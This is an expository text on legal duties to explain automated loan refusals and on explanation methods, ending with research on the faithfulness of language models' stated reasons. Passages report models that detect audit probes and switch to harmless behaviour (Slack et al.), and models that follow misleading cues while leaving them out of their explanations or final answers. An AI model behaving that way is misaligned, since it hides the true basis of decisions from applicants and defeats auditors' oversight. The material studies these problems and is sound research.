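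The Omnibus also introduced an explicit duty to disclose failure modes. Suppose a lender turns a general-purpose chatbot into a credit-scoring system and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then tell the lender about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it clearly specified that nobody should convert its system to a high-risk use. This duty also does not apply until December 2027.

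### What developers report about reasoning traces

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show how they comply. The code's safety and security chapter is for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report should show whether the model has materially changed the risks that developers have to manage. One of the code's examples is information about how well safeguards work, "e.g. if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans".

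This example concerns whether people can read the reasoning trace. A readable trace can still be unfaithful, and the example doesn't require the developer to test for that. The report goes to a regulator, so users learn nothing from it directly.

The European Union's amending regulation also lets the AI Office order companies to explain certain AI systems and give it access to them. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can fine companies for incorrect or misleading information. National supervisors still oversee most credit models at banks.

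### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons long before they used neural networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to notify the applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. These duties apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

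Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

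The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars:

- The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with complex algorithms. The CFPB's position was that a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that it gets no exemption because its model is too opaque to provide them.
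- Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest item if it failed to describe the real reason.

The CFPB has withdrawn both the 2022 and 2023 circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* list dates the withdrawal of the 2022 circular to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) includes the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn. The circulars interpreted existing duties, so the statute and Regulation B still bind lenders. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation.

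### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists lending among the areas covered and predictions among the relevant outputs. Organisations using these tools must notify consumers and, if the outcome is adverse, explain it within 30 days, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). Each violation can bring a civil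 penalty of up to $20,000.

People who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. The advocacy group EPIC points out that many organisations likely to use such tools are exempt, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The attorney general must also write detailed rules before the law takes effect, and these could affect what counts as an adequate explanation.

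### The UK's six types of explanation

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations now have more freedom to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. She also keeps the right to ask about the logic involved. UK courts may consider the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

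In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (the data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute published the most detailed British advice on what an explanation should contain, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It is not a statutory code, and it predates the 2025 act. It describes six types of explanation, which an organisation can combine to suit the decision and the person. The right-hand column applies them to the refused loan.

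| Type | What it covers | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language | Debt payments and late payments raised the estimate above the limit |
| Responsibility | Who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact | The name of the team that reviews refusals |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how the organisation used it | The income, debts and payment history on file |
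| Fairness | Steps taken to avoid bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | How refusal rates compare across groups |
| Safety and performance | Steps taken to make the system accurate, reliable and secure | How often past estimates matched actual defaults |
| Impact | The effects on the person and on society | What a refusal does to her chances of borrowing elsewhere |

Only the rationale requires the lender to explain why the model produced this particular estimate. The lender could supply most of the other items even if nobody understood the model, so the list is useful to an organisation with an opaque system.

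### The refused loan under EU and US rules

Suppose the loan applicant lives in the EU or the US and the lender refused her automatically in December 2026.

| Rule | Does it cover her? | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Yes, because the refusal was automatic | On request, which of her data the lender used and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, if the loan is within its scope and national law has implemented it | An explanation of the assessment and a review |
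| AI Act, Article 86 | Doubtful if the lender already used the model | The model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not until December 2027 | Nothing directly, since the information goes to the lender |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Yes | The principal reasons for the refusal |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | No, because it starts with decisions made in January 2027 | Nothing yet |

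The answer "Estimated chance of default: 31%. Application refused" would not satisfy Regulation B on its own, because it amounts to telling her that she missed a qualifying score. Two entries on the regulation's sample form are close to her case: excessive obligations in relation to income, and delinquent credit obligations. An EU lender would also have to explain how it used these facts to reach the result. None of the rules in the table expressly entitles her to be told that the true figure could lie between 22% and 40%.

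Suppose the lender uses a language model, and its output attributes the estimate to her debts when her postcode actually drove it. That explanation would break the American rule, since the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. It would also fall short of the European standard, which requires the principles "actually applied". Both systems therefore require something close to faithfulness, but neither sets a test for it.

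Regulation B's commentary shows how much easier this was with older models. A traditional scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor. In one accepted method, the lender compares her points with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. If those applicants averaged 40 points for debt burden and 30 for payment history, and she received 15 and 18, the gaps are 25 and 12, so debt burden is listed first. A language model that reads the whole application has no such points to compare. The lender might ask it for reasons instead, but a plausible reply could hide the postcode's role from both the lender and the applicant.

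In Europe, the Vienna court did ask about verifying the accuracy of the information a company provides. A court or data protection authority can investigate, but the ruling doesn't require a lender to run a particular experiment or stay below a set error rate. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog post, describes a German paper arguing that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

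The CFPB's 2022 circular came closest to requiring lenders to test their explanations. In a footnote, the agency warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and said that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations. The circular has since been withdrawn. Regulation B still requires accurate reasons but lets lenders decide how to check them.

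## Choosing the form of the explanation

The laws described so far mostly let the organisation choose what form its explanation takes. A lender could give a refused applicant a list of weighted factors, a description of a change that would have got her the loan, or a paragraph of prose. The right choice depends on which forms the model allows and what she wants to do with the explanation.

### Replaying the rules that ran

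MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, could do more than list the rules behind a diagnosis. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes the history tree, a record the program kept while it questioned a doctor. Each entry held a goal, such as identifying a bacterium, along with the rules MYCIN had tried and whether each had succeeded or why it had failed.

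Doctors explored this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. In a sample session, MYCIN displayed a question about whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program responded that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then listed three facts it had already established and the rule it was trying. Under that rule, given those facts, an infection from outside the hospital would be strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae family. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal, which was to identify the organism. HOW showed the evidence for a fact. For one fact MYCIN cited another rule, and for another it cited the doctor's own answer to question 11.

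These explanations were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN displayed the rules it had actually used. But it had no information about why those rules held, so it could not give the medical justification for them. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the same book, describes this as a severe limitation in teaching, because a student who has never learned the rules needs more than a reminder of them.

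### Models simple enough to read

A training procedure can also produce rules short enough to print. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example, a set of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else.

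An algorithm called CORELS found this list by searching for the one that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each piece has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

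Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models like this, instead of opaque models explained by a second model. If the second model matches the first model's predictions 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong the other 10%. Even a complete match wouldn't show that the two models use the same information. For example, an opaque model might predict arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce many of those predictions using race, and so give the false explanation that the first model predicted someone's arrest because he was black.

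Rudin's disputed claim is that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, as in a loan application. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance far more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and training again. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) also found no strict trade-off for tabular data. However, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues found opaque models did better on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, though by a limited margin.

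The newest opaque models have widened the gap. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared many models on four collections of datasets. The models included TabICLv2, a pretrained network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts new rows without further training, and the explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

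| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, a large set of decision trees (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Explainable boosting machine (readable) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The explainable boosting machine nearly matches CatBoost, an older kind of black box, but is 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2. On 1,000 applications, that would mean 14 to 51 more wrong predictions. However, the comparison used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, and nobody improved the data after seeing the results, the step Rudin considers most valuable. A lender with hundreds of thousands of past loans would have to measure the difference on its own data.

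Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were. The lender should try several such methods, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as default.

Eisenberg and colleagues also offer a compromise that trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points. For each prediction, their method uses the pretrained network to select similar past cases, then fits a linear rule that makes the prediction. A reader can see what each input contributes to the rule's score, but not why the network selected those cases. An input with zero weight in the rule may still have affected the prediction by influencing which cases the network selected.

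### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A lender that keeps an opaque model can try feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. A popular method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It creates many altered versions of the applicant's file, asks the model for an estimate of each one, and fits a simple model to the answers, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real file. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

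L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here *f* is the lender's model and πₓ measures closeness to the applicant's file *x*. L measures how badly *g* matches *f* near that file, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts about atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which had nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer could use this finding to clean up the data. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that LIME's simple linear explanation may not be faithful if the model behaves very irregularly even near the case being explained.

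SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose there are *n* factors, and let *v*(S) be the model's average prediction when only the factors in a set S are known. The Shapley value of factor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of factors in S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when factor *i* becomes known. The first weights that change by the share of possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*.

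Suppose the loan model's average estimate is 0.10 when neither debt nor late payments are known, 0.20 with debt alone, 0.22 with late payments alone and 0.31 with both. The two factors can be revealed in only two orders.

| Order | Debt adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.31 − 0.20 = 0.11 |
| Late payments first | 0.31 − 0.22 = 0.09 | 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 |
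| Average | 0.095 | 0.115 |

The averages add up to 0.21, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.31. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing factor's contribution must be zero, and a factor's contribution must not fall when the model is changed so that the factor has more influence.

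However, the lender refused the applicant because her estimate exceeded 0.25, and the Shapley values don't include that limit. The table shows that the estimate stays below 0.25 with either factor alone, a useful fact that the lender would have to report separately.

Computing the values exactly soon becomes impractical, because each extra factor doubles the number of sets. Twenty factors give more than a million sets, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a sampling version of SHAP took about 54 seconds per prediction and LIME about 15. After setup, their own model took 0.03 seconds to make a prediction and explain it.

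### Why attributions can mislead

SHAP's results depend on how "unknown" is defined for a factor. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(S) as an average over cases that share the known values. SHAP could then attribute part of a prediction to a postcode the model never uses, because people in that area tend to have large debts. A common shortcut avoids this by treating the factors as independent, but it combines the applicant's debts with other people's payment histories, which can produce combinations that almost never occur.

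A dishonest lender could exploit these artificial applicants. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate against real people but switch to a harmless rule when it detects an artificial case. LIME and SHAP then attribute its decisions to the factors in that rule. An auditor who suspects discrimination therefore also needs to examine the model's decisions on real applications.

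Honest users face another difficulty, because the methods can give different explanations for the same case. Krishna and colleagues found that these disagreements were common and that practitioners tended to resolve them with rules of thumb. Eisenberg and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on four artificial tasks where they knew which inputs had generated the right answers, and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out those inputs. Their scores were within 0.03 of each other on three tasks, but on the fourth LIME scored 0.96 and SHAP 0.56, even though both were explaining the same network. SHAP wasn't necessarily wrong about the network, since other inputs in that task could also help to predict the answer.

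Many methods for explaining predictions about images produce heatmaps, also called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's internal numbers with random ones, which destroys what it has learned. A map that explains the network should then change noticeably. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed this check and a related one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method whose map of a bird still showed a clear outline after the randomisation.

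In the related check, the researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Many methods still produced a sensible-looking map of a zero. For some methods, numerical comparisons found differences that were hard to see, but people normally judge these maps by eye. A map may convey little even about a working network. In an example from Rudin, the map of the evidence that a picture showed a husky looked almost the same as the map for a flute.

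*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for methods whose contributions add up in the way Shapley values do, any contribution can occur in a model with any pattern of behaviour near a given case. In the loan case, debt's contribution of 0.095 would be compatible with an estimate that falls, stays the same or rises when the applicant pays off a little debt. From that number alone, she could do no better than guess at random which would happen.

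*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that this proof relies on complex models, but shows that attribution to single inputs can also fail for very simple models if the inputs are correlated. It proposes attributing predictions to groups of inputs instead. A lender could group closely related facts, such as how many payments were late and how recently.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan can be told directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose describing a small change to her file that would have led to a different decision. For the refused loan, an invented result might read:

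> If your debt payments had been 38% of your income instead of 42%, we would have estimated your chance of default at 24% and approved the loan.

To find such a change, the software leaves the model alone and searches for an altered file *x*′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new estimate f(x′) is from the target y′ of 24%. The second is the distance between the altered file and the real one. In practice, the software raises λ until the estimate is close enough to the target.

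The distance has to make different kinds of change comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much factor *k* typically varies between people. Suppose it is 8 percentage points for the debt ratio and 24 months for credit history. Lowering the debt ratio by 4 points then counts as 0.5, while adding 18 months of credit history counts as 0.75. If either change would bring the estimate to 24%, the software reports the debt ratio. This distance also favours changing a few factors a lot over changing many factors slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

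A poor choice of distance gives absurd advice. The same researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, the search produced a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and −1.6 for another student. Adjusting the distance for how much each factor varies reduced the 8.4 to 2.9.

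The experiment also revealed bias. The suggested changes for black students included becoming white, which proved that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on, so the absence of a factor doesn't prove that it had no effect. If the loan applicant's counterfactual mentions only debt, her postcode may still have raised the estimate.

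This form can be very useful to someone who wants to act. An applicant who learns that the threshold is near 38% knows that it is worth getting the paid-off car loan removed from her file, since that would bring her debt ratio well below the threshold. The lender would still need to run the model again, because the explanation covers only the one altered file.

Rudin objects that the smallest change according to a formula may not be the easiest one for a particular person. One applicant might find it easier to pay off a debt and another to earn more, and the lender's data may not show which. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals to address this. The Court of Justice's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case makes this form of explanation attractive to European companies, but a company that chooses which counterfactuals to show could leave out any that embarrass it.

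### Past cases, citations and written reasons

Doctors and lawyers often check a decision by comparing it with earlier ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites this practice to support models that predict from similar past cases. With such a model, a lender could tell an applicant that 6 of the 20 past borrowers most like her had defaulted. Eisenberg and colleagues found that a method using the 20 nearest cases was 0.8 to 4.7 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

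An explanation that cites similar cases is faithful only if the model used those cases to make its prediction. Software can instead look up similar borrowers after a neural network has made its prediction, but those borrowers only illustrate the result. The reader also needs to know what "similar" means, and a network may measure similarity in a way that nobody can easily describe. Lenders also can't show an applicant other customers' files.

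A system that answers factual questions can instead cite its sources. A citation lets the reader check whether a document supports the answer, without knowing anything about the model. It doesn't show that the model based its answer on the document, because a language model can write an answer first and find a supporting source afterwards. In the loan example, a bank statement would support the claim that debt payments are 42% of income, but not the claim that this raised the estimate.

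Written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to get from a language model. They require no extra software, and the reader can ask follow-up questions in ordinary language. But they may not reflect how the model reached its prediction, so they need the tests described in the next section.

### Maps of a network's computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's internal numbers to try to work out the steps it takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for these explanations. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. For example, one program might multiply 6 by 7 by repeated addition and another by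 looking up the answer in a table. Both return 42, so they differ only in their intermediate steps.

In a method called causal tracing, researchers take a question that a language model answers correctly and add noise to its internal values until it fails. They then restore the original values in one place at a time. If restoring the values in one place brings back the right answer, that place probably carried information the model needed. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 and concluded that the models they studied stored facts mainly in particular components of their middle layers. Later studies suggest that facts are usually spread more widely, so a single experiment may not show everywhere a fact is stored.

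More recent tracing has produced detailed results for narrow tasks, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that extending such work depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods networks learn for handling new cases. They also accept that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

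The loan applicant could do little with a map like this, but an auditor might use one to check whether information about the applicant's postcode affects the estimate. The auditor would need access to the network's internal numbers, which a lender that rents its model from another company may be unable to provide.

### Matching the form to the purpose

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, argue that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and helps the person act in a more informed way. They say it need only be approximately true. But for a loan refusal, an approximate explanation that leaves out the postcode could hide the fact the applicant needs to contest the decision. The table starts from the reader's purpose, and a lender may need several of the forms it lists for the same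 refusal.

| Purpose | Suitable form | What it takes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the steps of a rule-based program | Rule chain | Written rules and a record of which ones ran | It gives no grounds for the rules |
| Check or contest how a decision used the facts | Readable model | Time to build it, and sometimes a loss of accuracy | It may miss patterns that an opaque model would use |
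| Look for suspicious inputs while developing a model | Feature attribution | Usually many extra runs of the model | Methods disagree, and a model can deceive them |
| Learn what would have changed the decision | Counterfactual explanation | A search, with a sensible measure of distance | The change may be unrealistic, and other causes stay hidden |
| Compare a decision with precedents | Similar past cases | Past outcomes and a measure of similarity | The model may not have used those cases |
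| Check a factual claim | Cited sources | Documents the reader can open | The source may not support the claim |
| Ask questions in ordinary language | Written reasons | A language model | The reasons may be plausible but unfaithful |
| Investigate how a network works | Map of internal computation | Access to the network and expert time | The map may cover only a small part of the computation |

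## Testing whether stated reasons name what moved the answer

Usually nobody can check whether a language model's written reasons are faithful, because nobody knows what produced the answer. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves. For example, if they add an opinion to a question and the model's answer changes to match it, they know the opinion influenced the answer and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

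### The hint test

The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the option in the cue.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

A model that ignored the cue has no influence to disclose, which is why the third step drops those cases.

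Researchers also have to decide which questions and cues to use. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without help, and its cues always point to a wrong answer, so the model's own confusion is less likely to explain a change. Its questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the cued answer. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a study of eleven models, the rate at which models followed complex cues fell by about half when the researchers excluded questions that the models couldn't solve alone.

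Results from tests that use only wrong cues may not hold for helpful ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Correcting for chance

Some answers would have changed even without the cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) put the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of each question, and 1% to 4% of answers switched. When the added text was a professor's opinion, 18.7% of DeepSeek-R1's answers switched to the professor's option. A few of those switches were probably due to chance, and omitting a cue from an explanation is not a fault if the cue had no effect.

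Suppose each question has four options. After the researchers add the cue, 20% of answers move to the cued option and 4% move to one of the two other new answers. Nothing pointed to those two, so chance accounts for about 2% each. About 2% would have moved to the cued option by chance too, so the cue accounts for about 18 of the 20 points. If 40% of the explanations for answers that moved to the cued option mention the cue, that is 8 points. Dividing by 18 instead of 20 raises the rate from 40% to about 44%.

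In general, let *p* be the share of answers that move to the cued option, *q* the share that move to any other new answer, *n* the number of options and *m* the raw mention rate. Then

corrected rate = m × p / (p − q / (n − 2))

This correction assumes that chance moves spread evenly over the options and that the explanations for them never mention the cue. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the error hardly matters when the cue is strong. When the cue is weak, the correction can change the result a lot. If only 4% of answers had moved to the cued option, half of those moves would be due to chance, and the same raw 40% would become 80%.

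### An underwriter's opinion in the loan file

Suppose the lender uses a language model that reads the whole application, estimates the chance of default and writes its reasons. To test the reasons, the lender takes 1,000 applications that the model refused and adds a sentence to each, saying that an earlier underwriter (an employee who assesses loan risk) considered the applicant safe. In our applicant's case, the estimate falls from 31% to 24%, and the model approves the loan. It gives her steady income and the modest size of the loan as its reasons and doesn't mention the underwriter's opinion.

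The formula doesn't work here because there is no third possible decision from which to estimate chance. The lender can instead run the same files with a neutral sentence in place of the opinion. Suppose 30 refusals become approvals with the neutral sentence and 150 with the opinion, and 60 of the 150 explanations mention the underwriter. The raw rate is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Subtracting the 30 changes attributed to chance from the 150 makes it 60 out of 120, or 50%.

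The lender should compare the estimates as well as the decisions, because an opinion that lowers an estimate from 31% to 27% has influenced the model even though the applicant is still over the limit.

It may be reasonable for the model to use an underwriter's opinion, and the test checks only whether the explanation discloses it. But models also follow opinions that deserve no weight. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told three small models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a particular answer was right, and ran each question hundreds of times. All three sources made the suggested answer more likely, and the dog had nearly the same effect as the friend. In a further experiment with two of the models, the suggestion still made the answer more likely when they told the models that its source was never right. The lender therefore can't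 assume that marking an old opinion "unreliable" will cancel its effect.

### Early results

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers arranged the prompts so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

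Those models wrote out their steps only because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

Reasoning models still did better than ordinary ones. In another study, reported by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned cues 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, mentioned them only 7% of the time. The result seems to depend on how researchers run the test, since DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in one study and 59% in the other.

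### Twelve open-weight models

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a written cue moved the answer to the option it suggested.

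Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged the cue as a reason for the answer. The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are not corrected for chance. Model size explained very little of the difference between models. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

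DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit and so easier to mention, that the company hosting the model may have updated it, and that the judging was more lenient. A lender would need to know all of this to interpret a claim of "75% faithful" in a supplier's brochure.

### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

A trace can mention a cue without giving it as a reason. For example, the lender's model might write, "An earlier underwriter considered the applicant safe. Looking at the figures independently, her income is steady." A reader would conclude that the underwriter's opinion made no difference.

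In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. Having a panel of three language models judge the cases the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, the figure was 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods for each kind of cue.

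| Cue | What the prompt contained | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor's view | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that appeared to contain the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The answer that the grading software expected | 80.6% | 77.7% |
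| Unauthorised access | An answer supposedly taken from a private database | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The professor's opinion produced the largest gap between the two methods. In 883 of 2,034 cases, the phrase search and panel counted an acknowledgment where Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened only twice. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first with 98.9% under one method and seventh with 68.3% under the other.

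Young had no human labels to show which method was right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compared a language-model judge with their own reading. The two agreed 80% of the time, but most explanations in their data didn't mention the cue, so a judge could agree with people most of the time by always answering "no". Only 36% of the mentions that the judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Anyone who commissions a hint test should ask for both of these percentages and decide beforehand whether a passing mention is enough.

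### More in the trace than in the answer

Models often acknowledge a cue in the trace but not in the final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found cue-related words in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. A third paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading cue.

| | Answer mentions the cue | Answer omits the cue |
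|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the cue | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits the cue | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used cue-related words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the cue in the trace but left it out of the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

The keyword search probably exaggerates the gap. Its keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear by accident in a trace thousands of tokens long. The prompts also told the models to select one answer, so a short reply may have omitted the cue because nobody had asked for reasons. But it is hard to explain by keywords alone why one model had mentions in 93% of traces and 0% of answers.

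This matters for a duty to explain because the applicant normally receives only the final answer. A lender that tests the traces instead has not tested the stated reasons it sends out.

### Where and how the cue arrives

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but a lender's model might fetch the underwriter's note from a database while it works. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cue's location matters, using 15 open-weight models and 5,000 prompts with cues. The prompts concerned matters of opinion or style, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue revealed the user's preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as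 the emails themselves, from which the model had to infer the preference.

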